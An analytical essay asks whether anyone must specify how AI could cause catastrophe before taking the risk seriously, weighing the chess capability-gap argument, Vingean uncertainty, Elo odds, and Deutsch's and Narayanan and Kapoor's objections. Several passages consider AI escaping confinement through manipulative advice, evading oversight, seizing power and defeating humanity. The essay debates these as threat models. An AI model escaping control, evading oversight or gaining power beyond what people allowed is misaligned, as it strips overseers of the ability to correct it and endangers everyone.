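# Must we be able to say how AI could cause a catastrophe before we take the risk seriously?

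## The question, and what "specific" and "seriously" can mean

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems cause harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or extinction. Doubters often ask how exactly an AI would kill people or take power away from them. The usual reply is that you can't say how Magnus Carlsen, the five-time world champion, would beat you at chess, but you know that he would. This reply is an instance of the capability-gap argument, which holds that when the gap in ability between two parties is large enough, we can predict who will win without predicting how.

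Doubters ask for different things. The Chicago columnist Neil Steinberg, in *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, wanted "the specifics". He put the question to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and got back four categories of danger. In one, the AI would "neutralize" any human who stood in the way of its goal, and Steinberg again asked how. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, frames his demand in terms of risk analysis. He defines risk as R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of some hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. He grants that the exposure is enormous, since it could include every human life from some point in the next decade onward. But he objects that the hazard is named only as "AI", which he thinks is too imprecise for a discussion of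 human extinction.

Arguments about how AI could cause a catastrophe often go in a circle. Someone describes a scenario, perhaps one involving nanobots. A doubter finds a flaw in it and is told that the flaw doesn't matter, because a more intelligent machine would think of something better. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh calls this an "annoying catch-22": only a superintelligence (an AI more capable than humans across the board) could tell us what a superintelligence would do. His irritation seems fair, because on those terms no objection to any scenario can count. But the people who offer scenarios have a complaint too, because they gave an example when asked for one, and the doubter then treated a flaw in the example as a flaw in the whole claim.

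### How often people make the argument

Some evidence suggests that the chess reply, though famous, isn't the main argument of those who worry about AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026. For each conclusion a guest reached about AI, the models reconstructed a "reasoning chain", meaning the conclusion and its supporting premises. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models then grouped the chains on each side by the causal mechanism they relied on.

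One group, labelled "intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable", holds six chains from four speakers. They argue roughly that AI passes human-level intelligence, that a far more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones, and that humans therefore cannot control it, bargain with it or contest what it does. A neighbouring group, on AI minds whose methods humans cannot imagine, holds five chains, also from four speakers. By comparison, twelve speakers argued in 14 chains that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human welfare) would eliminate humanity, and ten speakers argued in 11 chains that technology in general is advancing faster than humans can control it.

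The doubter's half of the exchange is even rarer. In two chains, guests dismissed predictions of doom as speculation about unknown mechanisms, to which nobody can validly assign a probability. In a third, a guest complained that believers make up a mechanism when asked for one. Ten speakers made a different optimistic argument, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

I would not rely heavily on these counts. They come from a single show with guests of the host's choosing. Two doctoral students checked a sample of the chains and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, but they checked only how the chains were extracted, not how the models sorted them into mechanisms. The chess reply is also a retort, so guests will mostly make it only if somebody presses the question. And the capability gap is a premise in some arguments counted in the bigger groups. The argument about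 misaligned superintelligence, for example, starts from AI systems that have become "vastly more capable". Most likely, few guests rest their whole case on the gap, while many use it as one step. If so, refuting the capability-gap argument would weaken many pessimistic arguments but defeat only a few.

Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic with pessimistic chains of premises and looked for the premises where each pair first disagreed. For existential risk, 40 per cent of these root disagreements concerned causes, 26 per cent concerned forecasts, and only 19 per cent concerned present facts, although facts made up 39 per cent of the premises. So the two sides mostly disagree about what would lead to what, even when nobody explicitly asks how a catastrophe would happen.

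### The terms

A harm becomes a catastrophe when nobody is left to put things right, as when a fire destroys a whole town, including its fire station. In practice, people draw the line in very different places. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California Assembly analyses show that the harm must come from a single incident and that an earlier draft set the figure at 100 people. Extinction would kill about a hundred million times as many. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some people, and to others the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The definition affects how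 hard a demand for detail is to meet, because it is easy to describe how fifty people might die in one incident and much harder to describe how everyone might.

A capability gap is a large difference between two parties in the ability to reach goals in some domain. An adult hiding a birthday present from a four-year-old has one. A gap in one domain may not extend to another, so Magnus Carlsen's advantage over you at chess is no guide to which of you swims faster. The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea of a ladder of intelligence that runs from animals through humans to superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can know only what observation and experiment have taught it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3,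 even if the word is hard to define. He cites a spoof paper which "proves" that no machine can be larger than a human, because everything is big in some ways and small in others, although a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a human. Alexander is right that a vague word can still apply clearly in extreme cases, but his example doesn't show which domain matters here. To prevail over humanity, AI would need an advantage in something like getting its way in the world, which is a much less clearly defined domain than chess.

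Shoplifting can illustrate the remaining terms. A scenario is a described sequence of events that leads from the present to the harm. For example, on Friday at four a boy in a green coat asks the clerk about batteries while his friend fills a bag by the door. A threat model is less detailed than a scenario. It describes who or what could cause a harm, by what general means and with which capabilities, such as thieves who work in pairs, one of whom distracts the staff. The path is the particular steps taken, including which aisle the thieves use and which pocket they fill. The outcome is the class of end states those steps lead to, here any month that ends with stock missing. A shopkeeper can be sure of the outcome from the till receipts without ever learning the path.

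### How much detail, and how seriously

"Specific" covers at least four amounts of detail:

- A full forecast of the path, with who acts, when, in what order and to what effect.
- One workable example, or possibility proof, which shows that a thing can happen without showing that it is likely or that it will happen that way.
- A class of harms with its means, which is what a threat model supplies.
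- No account of means at all.

Most published answers to "how exactly?" are threat models. Axios asks the question in those words and describes two broad paths. In one, people turn very powerful AI into a weapon. In the other, people lose control of it, and it attacks infrastructure while evading oversight. Like Axios, California's legislators described broad dangers without naming a pathogen or a date. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the dangers they listed include cyberattacks that a model carries out autonomously and expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

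Writers also shift from one level to another, sometimes within a paragraph. *Facing ai extinction* (2023), an article in New Scientist, starts with a comparison: humans used their cognitive abilities to outcompete other species for resources, many of those species died out, and AI could do the same to us. The word "outcompete" is the only description of the means. The article then takes a "less abstract" step, in which AI displaces humans economically and then, through manipulation, politically, which supplies means but still no story. A single text can also serve two purposes. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the non-profit AI Futures Project that in one version ends with a bioweapon, has the form of a full forecast. A reader can still take it as one workable example, in which case a wrong date doesn't weaken the point.

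This is why Steinberg and Benthall need different answers. A decent threat model would give Benthall a hazard to put into his formula, or at least the beginnings of one. Steinberg had already received something close to a threat model and was not satisfied. Walsh ranks five scenarios from vaguest to most precise and says they also run from least to most probable. He may be right, since he is comparing different scenarios. But adding detail to any one scenario doesn't make it more likely, because each detail is one more thing that has to come true.

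"Seriously" is just as vague. The journalist Jesse Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that some smart people take seriously the claim that AI might kill us, while others call it hysterical nonsense. Many positions lie between these two. A person who takes the risk seriously may be doing any of four things.

People who take the risk seriously may give it a probability too large to ignore. Evan Hubinger, a senior member of staff at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills us all within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to CNA. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, though he told CNN that anyone who offers such figures is "just making a wild guess". They may research the risk, which does not require a high probability, since research is partly meant to estimate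 it. They may accept costly measures, such as laws, delays or unreleased products. Or they may be confident that catastrophe will come. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI soon, with anything like modern methods, would be "a death sentence".

A person can hold one of these attitudes without another. A householder who buys fire insurance spends money to guard against a fire without expecting one. *Facing ai extinction* suggests that many people might switch on a system that had a 99 per cent chance of making them extremely rich and powerful and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. They would have given the danger a probability, quite possibly an accurate one, and gone ahead anyway.

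### A burglar, a virus and a chess opponent

Whether we need a scenario, and how detailed it must be, depends on what we mean by taking a risk seriously. For example, a couple might fit a better lock to their back door because someone could come while the house is empty and force whatever is easiest to force. They have no idea who would do it or when, but this threat model is enough to justify buying a lock. Before bricking up the ground-floor windows, they would want to know that burglars in their area come in through windows. To claim they were certain of a burglary this year, they would need a figure for how often burglars visit their street rather than a scenario.

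Suppose that doctors in one city report a dozen patients with a pneumonia that no test can identify, and nobody knows how it spreads. A health ministry would be right to consider an epidemic likely enough to warrant attention and to pay for laboratory work. It would be odd to withhold the money until somebody could explain how the disease spreads, because the laboratory work is meant to find that out. Choosing protective measures is harder, since whether to recommend masks or boiling water depends on whether the disease spreads through air or water. Some steps, such as isolating the patients, make sense either way.

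An amateur playing Carlsen can be confident that she will lose without being able to say how. The most demanding kind of seriousness, confidence that the bad outcome will happen, can therefore go with the least detail. But that confidence doesn't help her defend herself during the game. She would need to see at least some of his threats coming, and if she can't, her only reliable way to avoid losing is not to play.

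In all three cases we have a record to draw on, whether crime figures, earlier epidemics or many games of chess. We have no comparable record of AI catastrophes, because AI has not yet caused one on the scale at issue. People who agree about burglars, viruses and grandmasters can therefore still disagree about which of them AI resembles.

They can also disagree about what it means when somebody cannot say how. A homeowner who checked every door and window may have forgotten the skylight, and in that case the danger is real and the homeowner has failed to imagine it. Another homeowner lies awake over a noise, cannot say what could have made it, and has only a vague fear. Both would say, "I don't know how, but something could get in." Walsh's version of the believers' argument is that asking us to foresee what a superintelligence would do is like asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear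 war. The dog can't, but it also barks at the postman, who is harmless. A doubter who has looked for a route to catastrophe and found none is no better placed, since there may be no route or the doubter may have missed it. *Facing ai extinction* observes that no safe experiment can definitively tell us whether an AI system would kill everyone, and people often dismiss the concern for that reason.

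## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

The claim that we can predict how a contest will end without predicting the moves owes a good deal to a rejected short story. In 1966 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence. He never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account of the letter appears in *Vinge's Law*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the articles on AI. Yudkowsky draws the lesson that authors can't write characters much smarter than themselves, because they would have to be that smart to know how such characters think. Authors can cheat a little by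 choosing a puzzle whose answer they already know, or by spending months on one that the character solves in seconds. But the second trick only produces a character who thinks fast, which is easier to write than one who thinks better.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, treated a difficulty of science-fiction writers as a limit on predicting the real future. They had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future", he said, because their most careful extrapolations soon led to minds they could not imagine. Yet he confidently predicted what such a mind could do when he discussed a proposal to lock up a superhuman AI and use only its results. Suppose, he wrote, that masters who think a million times more slowly than you have confined you to your house. He had little doubt that, given some years of your own time, you could offer them "helpful advice" that would incidentally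 set you free. He predicted the escape without saying what the advice would be.

Other writers thought we could see further past it, and *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) collects some of their replies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics let us at least rule out some futures. Both predicted broad results or limits without claiming to know the steps.

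### Why the moves are hard to predict

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the point from fictional characters to real agents. A less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in a domain too complicated for perfect play. The example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. Its programmers could not play that well, so they can't have known its moves in advance, although they knew it would try to win. Yampolskiy uses the same reasoning in a proof by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make them, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

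The principle is weaker than it sounds, because it applies only to what we can predict unaided and in time. A reader of the Arbital entry pointed out that anybody could, in theory, work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and find its next move. But Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. We can also predict some moves without this work. If Deep Blue is in check and has only one legal reply, a beginner can predict it.

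More importantly, we can't tell whether an agent will win from the fact that its moves are hard to predict. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that an AI might keep surprising people by searching a part of a problem they find hard to think about, even if it is less competent than they are overall. A toddler's chess moves are also hard to predict, but a toddler would lose to a good player. So we need some other reason to predict that Deep Blue will win.

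### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

Yudkowsky looked for that support in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He asks what he is predicting when he calls Kasparov a highly intelligent chess player, since he doesn't know what moves Kasparov would make. To make the problem harder, he imagines Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. If he had to guess the next move in a given position, he would pick the best move he could find, whichever of them was playing.

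He still expects Kasparov to win. His belief that Kasparov is the better player amounts to a prediction that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov. This prediction is still testable, because a vast number of other positions would refute it. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on a Kasparov win and the less on a draw or a loss.

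The essay's other example is a drive to the airport. You are visiting a distant city, and a friend who lives there offers to drive you to your flight through a neighbourhood you don't know. At each junction you can't predict whether your friend will turn left, right or go straight on, but you are confident that you will end up at the airport. If your friend lived in another part of the city, the turns would be different, but you would be just as confident.

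The airport prediction is unusual because you can predict where the journey will end without knowing the route, or even where it starts. You do need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, can plan and drive well enough to get you there, and knows the city. Astronomers, by contrast, predict where a planet will be by starting from where it is now and running a model forward. Some predictions of this kind have a shortcut. If a coin shows heads and somebody turns it over once a minute, you can work out that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without picturing every turn, but the same rule also gives the face of the coin at any minute in between.

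Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses its title term for being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure what its actions will achieve. As the agent becomes more capable, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome. The article therefore rejects the view that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own, a conclusion we might have drawn from Vinge's wall.

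### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital uses an imaginary chess player to show that Vingean uncertainty differs from ordinary ignorance. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you assign a probability to each legal move. Even a complete beginner can do this and be well calibrated. If there are 20 legal moves and you give each a probability of 5 per cent, the moves you call 5 per cent likely will happen 5 per cent of the time.

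RandomBlue is a hypothetical program that takes Deep Blue's place. On each turn, it picks a move at random, using the probabilities you would have given Deep Blue's possible moves in that position. If you thought Deep Blue had a 30 per cent chance of moving its bishop, RandomBlue moves its bishop 30 per cent of the time. Your forecast of the next move in any position is therefore the same for both programs. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do far better against RandomBlue.

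A much simpler game shows how both can be true. It lasts ten turns, and on each turn the player chooses between two moves, A and B. One is sound and the other loses the game. They look equally good to you, but an expert always sees which is sound. A random player tosses a coin.

On every turn, you give A a probability of one half for both players, for the expert because you don't know whether A is the sound move, and for the random player because you don't know how the coin will land. Your forecasts for whole games are also the same, because you give each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten moves an equal probability for either player. But the expert wins every time, while the random player gets all ten moves right only once in 1,024 games.

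The difference shows up when we ask how often a player's move and the sound move go together. These are your probabilities for a single turn:

| What happens | Expert | Random player |
|---|---|---|
| Plays A, and A is sound | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Plays A, and B is sound | 0 | 1/4 |
| Plays B, and A is sound | 0 | 1/4 |
| Plays B, and B is sound | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The chance that a player chooses A is the sum of the first two rows, which is one half in both columns. The chance that the player chooses the sound move is the sum of the first and last rows, which is 1 for the expert and one half for the random player. You give each move the same probability for both players, but only the expert's choice depends on which move is sound. Arbital points out that this can only happen because you can't work out everything that follows from the rules. If you could, you would know which move was sound and forecast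 it for the expert with certainty.

You should also react differently to a surprising move from each player. Suppose you now understand the game better, and on each turn you are 90 per cent sure which of the two moves is sound. If the expert plays the other one, you should conclude that you misjudged the position. If a player who picks moves at random with your 90/10 odds plays it, you should think there is a 90 per cent chance that it has just lost the game. In the same way, an unexpected move should make you more pessimistic about your own chances if Deep Blue plays it, and more optimistic if RandomBlue does.

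Better forecasts make the random player stronger, but only slowly. With your 90/10 forecasts, it plays your favourite move nine times in ten, and that move is right 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it plays the alternative, which is right 10 per cent of the time. Overall it finds the sound move 82 per cent of the time, so it would get through all ten turns only about 14 per cent of the time, and through forty turns about once in 2,800 games. In real chess, most second-best moves don't lose at once, but small errors still add up.

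RandomBlue is therefore only as weak as the person whose forecasts it uses. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) contains an earlier version of the example, with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue. One commenter there imagined Kasparov himself supplying the probabilities and thought the resulting player would crush nearly everyone. Somebody who had solved chess completely would put all the probability on winning moves, and the random copy would play perfectly. Another commenter pointed out that if your opponent picks legal moves at random, you can't predict the moves but can predict that you will win. So unpredictable moves and a predictable result aren't enough for the capability-gap argument, which also needs the surprises to go against you.

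### Putting a number on the gap

Chess players measure gaps in strength with the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Each player has a rating that rises after good results and falls after bad ones. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score in a game against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equally rated players each expect half a point. A player who is 400 rating points behind expects 1/11 of a point, or about 0.09, and each further 400 rating points makes the odds roughly ten times worse.

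An amateur rated 1100 is 2,449 points below an engine rated 3549, which is roughly the level of the strongest programs. Dividing that difference by 400 gives about 6.12, and 10 to the power of 6.12 is about 1.3 million, so the amateur's expected score is about 1 in 1.3 million. In the game of sound and unsound moves, that is a little worse than the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row.

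This figure is an expected score, which counts a draw as half a win, so it is not quite the chance of winning. An amateur who never won but drew one game in about 660,000 would have the same expected score as one who won one game in 1.3 million and lost the rest.

The formula is also crude for such large rating gaps. Nobody has played the millions of games needed to check it. Engines' ratings come mostly from games against other engines, and amateurs' ratings come from games against other people, so the two numbers are not really on the same scale. FIDE, the international chess federation, has long treated most gaps of more than 400 points as if they were 400 when it updates players' ratings. And when the formula gives the amateur a one-in-a-million chance, the amateur's best chance of winning probably comes from things it leaves out, such as a computer crash or a mistyped move. Saying that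 the amateur will almost certainly lose would be safer than quoting the odds.

Still, the formula predicts the result from two numbers that summarise earlier results, and uses no information about openings, tactics or the position on the board. People can be confident that they would lose to Stockfish, a leading chess program, because of a long record of games, without understanding how it chooses its moves.

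### Ice cubes and lottery tickets

*Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, the introduction to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), divides predictions into hard calls, which are very difficult to make, and easy calls, which are straightforward from the right angle. Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of their examples of easy calls. We don't know which numbers you will pick in a lottery or which will come up, but we know that you won't win. We can't say where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after you drop it into hot water, but we know that the ice will melt. The book also counts it as an easy call that Stockfish will beat you at chess and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but it counts predicting how a superintelligence would do so as a hard call.

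The ice cube and Stockfish are predictable for different reasons. Ice melts in hot water because almost every way the molecules could move leads to the same end. Similarly, if you toss a fair coin 1,000 times, the chance of getting between 450 and 550 heads is above 99.8 per cent. The coin isn't aiming for that result, but nearly all the possible sequences contain roughly equal numbers of heads and tails. Your lottery ticket will almost certainly lose because nearly all the possible draws are losing ones.

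On the drive to the airport, by contrast, almost all the sequences of turns your friend could make end somewhere else. If your friend chose each turn by tossing a coin, you would almost certainly miss your flight. You arrive because your friend picks one of the few routes that work, and finds another if a road is closed. Unlike the ice cube's final state, the destination depends on a goal, so if you said halfway there that your flight left from a different airport, your friend would take you to that one instead.

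The two predictions therefore need different kinds of evidence. For the ice cube, you only need to know some physics and the temperature of the water. For the drive, you have to know things about your friend, and you could be wrong about them. For example, your friend might secretly want you to stay another week. Quirk complains that the physics analogy suggests the kind of confidence we have in a law of nature, and this seems a fair criticism. The ice cube shows that we can sometimes know an outcome without knowing the path, but it doesn't support any particular claim about what an agent will achieve.

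Easy calls can also be wrong. The book's own example is Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived when her airliner broke up in mid-air in 1972. Anyone told of the crash beforehand would reasonably have predicted her death.

### What the inference needs

Chess meets most of the conditions for the inference, starting with a known goal. The rules define winning, and a champion in a title match wants to win. But a grandmaster playing his six-year-old granddaughter may want to lose, so a prediction based only on skill could be wrong. To predict what an agent will bring about, we need to know its goal as well as its ability. Quirk's verdict on the book depends on the distinction between ability and goals. He accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would decide to.

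We may not need to know an agent's goal in full. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine whose purpose nobody can make out. If it contained superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried electrical power efficiently from one place to another, even without knowing what the power was for. Agents with very different final goals may have use for energy, just as people with very different plans want money. We can also infer a goal from what an agent's past actions had in common and expect more of the same, as a shopkeeper does when stock keeps vanishing. Both methods give less certain predictions than we can make in chess, where the rules fix the goal, because we could be wrong about what the agent wants.

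The inference also needs evidence of competence at the specific task, as with Carlsen and swimming. General driving skill is not enough for the trip to the airport, because a superb driver who arrived in the city yesterday and has no map may well get lost.

An agent must also have the means to act. Your friend needs a car, some petrol and a passable road. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a novice who plays one of the strongest chess programs. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows it won't tip the board over. Chess players normally start with the same pieces and take turns, so we rarely need to ask whether one of them has the means to win.

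Finally, there has to be room for superior play. Anyone who knows the basic strategy of noughts and crosses can always get at least a draw, so even the most intelligent machine imaginable could not outplay them. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* calls a domain "rich" when we can't see such a limit, either because there are too many possible strategies for us to find the best ones, as in chess, or because we know too little about how the domain works to say which results are possible, as in geopolitics. Yudkowsky warns that a domain can also be less closed than it looks. A machine that could only draw at noughts and crosses might still win if it found a way to get online and pay a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

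The two kinds of richness affect the capability-gap argument differently. Chess has too many strategies for us to predict the moves, but its rules allow only three results: a win, a draw or a loss. Nobody has a complete list of the possible results in geopolitics, so the complexity that keeps us from predicting an agent's moves there may also keep us from predicting the outcome. We therefore can't conclude that a more capable agent would get its way in a domain just because the domain is too rich for us to foresee what the agent would do. Chess also can't settle whether AI and humanity meet any of these conditions.

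### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch has an objection that would apply even if all these conditions held. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he argues that nobody can foretell outcomes that depend on knowledge not yet created. Popper argued that the course of history depends heavily on what people come to know, and that if we could say today what they will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. Deutsch calls attempts to foretell such outcomes prophecy, as opposed to prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works. An AI that defeated humanity would presumably use ideas that nobody has had yet, so on this view, saying that it would win is prophecy.

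Popper's argument resembles Vinge's principle. Popper argued that you can't foresee a discovery without making it, and Vinge's principle is that if you can foresee all of a stronger player's moves, you can play as well as that player. Both sides therefore agree that we can't know the path, but they disagree about whether we can still know the outcome.

It doesn't always. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number, so we can be confident that, if mathematicians keep looking, somebody will find a prime larger than the largest one now known. Nobody can say which number it will be, because identifying it and proving it prime would be finding it. Similarly, an amateur who plays Kasparov can be sure of losing, even though Kasparov may well come up with an idea at the board that no one has had before. Deutsch could accept both cases as predictions in his sense, because each has a good explanation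 behind it. He could also object that they are small, well-defined cases, unlike the fate of humanity. But then he would be asking for a good explanation of why an AI would win, which is reasonable, and he would no longer be ruling out every such forecast in advance.

The objection is stronger when we don't know whether there is anything to find. Euclid's proof guarantees a larger prime, and thousands of games have shown that there is nearly always a way to beat an amateur. Isaac Newton had no such guarantee when he took up alchemy. He was among the most capable people of his age and had a laboratory, where he worked at it for years, so a contemporary might have predicted that he would find a way to make gold. He failed because no chemical reaction turns another metal into gold. Someone who predicts that an AI will achieve something by undiscovered means needs some reason to think that such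 means exist. That reason need not describe the means, just as Euclid's proof doesn't name the next prime.

Deutsch also holds that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. On his view, an AI could have more speed and memory than us, but it couldn't understand anything that we couldn't in principle understand too. This is an argument about how large the capability gap could be, and it doesn't affect the inference from a large gap to a result. Vinge thought speed alone would be enough for his prisoner to escape.

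The argument about future knowledge does not favour optimists either. Anyone who says that people will work out a defence in time also relies on knowledge that nobody has created yet.

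## Whether the chess example carries over to AI and humanity

People usually put the capability-gap argument in a sentence or two and let the chess example do the rest. In full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will far exceed humans in the abilities that decide conflicts.
2. Its aims will conflict with ours.
3. Its advantage in those abilities will outweigh our head start in resources, such as people, money, weapons and control of the power supply.
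4. So AI would prevail over us, by whatever path.

Doubters tend to object to the words "by whatever path", and chess helps answer them. An amateur can know that she will lose to Stockfish without knowing how, so not being able to describe the path isn't enough to refute the conclusion. But chess supports only the step from the premises to the conclusion, and gives us no reason to believe the premises about AI. The engine's aims conflict with the amateur's because the rules of chess allow only one winner, and neither side has much of a head start because both begin with the same pieces.

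We therefore can't be as certain about AI as we are about Stockfish. Suppose someone thinks the premise about abilities is 90 per cent likely to be true. If it is, she thinks conflicting aims are 50 per cent likely, and if both premises hold, that AI's abilities are 60 per cent likely to outweigh our resources. Even if the final step is certain, the argument supports only a 27 per cent chance that AI would prevail. These numbers are invented, but anyone who is 99 per cent sure of the conclusion because of this argument must be at least that sure of every premise.

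### The abilities that decide conflicts

Chess has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. An engine can try out a line of play in its search with the guarantee that the real pieces will obey the same rules. A general planning an attack has no such guarantee and has to learn some of what he needs by trial and error. An advantage in calculation might therefore count for much less outside chess.

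In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, who is sceptical of the capability-gap argument, still thinks that most of these differences favour the more intelligent side. Secrets, new technology, betrayal and a far larger choice of strategies all give it more ways to use its intelligence. That seems right, but hidden information also makes any one contest harder to predict. The best poker player in the world loses many hands to competent amateurs, but her skill shows over a long evening. An AI could likewise lose a conflict with humanity through bad luck if the conflict resembled one big hand, but the luck would mostly even out if it consisted of thousands of small decisions, each of which the AI made a little better than we did.

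Chaos limits what any intelligence can foresee. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors in the forecast. Suppose the errors double every two days. A forecaster whose measurements were a thousand times more accurate than ours could see about ten doublings, or 20 days, further ahead. Measurements a million times more accurate would gain her only about 40 days. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about human affairs. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the error comes from chance, which nobody can remove. They think there are few real-world tasks in which human limits matter as much as they do in chess.

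But an agent often doesn't need a long forecast, because it can correct its course. A pilot can't predict the gusts she will meet on landing, but she lands safely by reacting to each one. Chaos is a good objection to scenarios in which an AI plans months ahead and every step goes as planned, but a much weaker one to scenarios in which the AI watches what happens and adjusts, particularly if it can react faster than we can.

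*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that superintelligence "is not omnipotence". Physics would still limit it, since it would have to get its energy from somewhere and carry it to where it was needed. The essay's main example is AlphaZero, the chess program that the AI company DeepMind revealed in 2017. Its author would bet his life savings that AlphaZero could win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won one. Yet AlphaZero found no secret shortcuts. It rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years, and it lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, another chess program.

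I agree with that conclusion, but the example also supports the other side. AlphaZero won by doing familiar things, such as guarding its king and attacking weak points, more consistently than people do. An AI that obeyed the laws of physics and used methods we would recognise might beat us in the same way.

An AI also wouldn't have to be better than us at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces that can't break through. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish scores the position as winning for White until its search reaches the point where the rules end the game, after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Stockfish still beats every human, partly because such positions are rare. So a system can make elementary mistakes and still be ahead of us in the abilities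 that matter. But a weakness matters more if opponents can steer the game towards it, and they may have more ways to do that outside chess.

The lack of a record is a more serious problem. Stockfish has played thousands of games, but AI and humanity have no similar history, and some doubters add that the argument can't be tested at all. Believers point to what humans did to less capable species, which is some evidence about large gaps in ability. But those species didn't design humans, train them or decide when to switch them on, so they are a poor guide to how we would fare. We therefore have to argue for the premise about abilities from what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, rather than from the chess example.

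### Conflicting aims

In chess, whatever one player gains the other loses. Most dealings between people aren't like that. A baker and her customer want different things and both come away better off, although either might be glad to cheat the other. AI systems and people could also have different aims without any reason to fight.

Superhuman ability can also work in our favour. When an amateur asks a chess website to review a game he lost, the site compares his moves with Stockfish's. Stockfish would easily beat him in a game, but here the same ability helps him learn because the program has a different task.

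One argument for expecting a conflict is that agents with very different final goals would all have use for energy and other resources. Whether such arguments work depends on how people build and train AI systems, and on whether an AI would do better by taking what it wants or by trading for it. Someone who is unconvinced that there would be a conflict, as Quirk is, can still accept everything the chess example shows.

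### Our head start

A chess player who finds the best move can play it, but in most of life a person can know what to do and be unable to do it. A prisoner may know which document would free him and have no way to get it. Narayanan and Kapoor make this distinction between capability and power, where power is the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that humans owe their power largely to technology rather than biology, and that we should concentrate on keeping AI systems from gaining much power of their own.

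Capability can be turned into power, though. A skilled trader can make money, and a persuasive speaker can find followers. People may also hand power over, since an assistant that can read your email and spend your money is more useful than one that can't. Vinge's imaginary prisoner got out by giving his jailers good advice. So the distinction shows that a more capable system isn't automatically more powerful, but it doesn't show that such a system won't gain power. Whether it does depends on what people let AI systems do, and on how well they can tell when a system does more than they allowed.

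A related argument relies on how long a catastrophe would take to develop. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Torben Swoboda, Risto Uuk, Lode Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it as the argument from checkpoints for intervention. Between today's systems and an AI that could destroy us, people would have many chances to notice the danger and step in, so a catastrophe would happen only if we failed every time. This sounds very reassuring if the checkpoints are independent. With ten of them and an 80 per cent chance of catching the problem at each, the chance of missing it every time would be about one in ten million.

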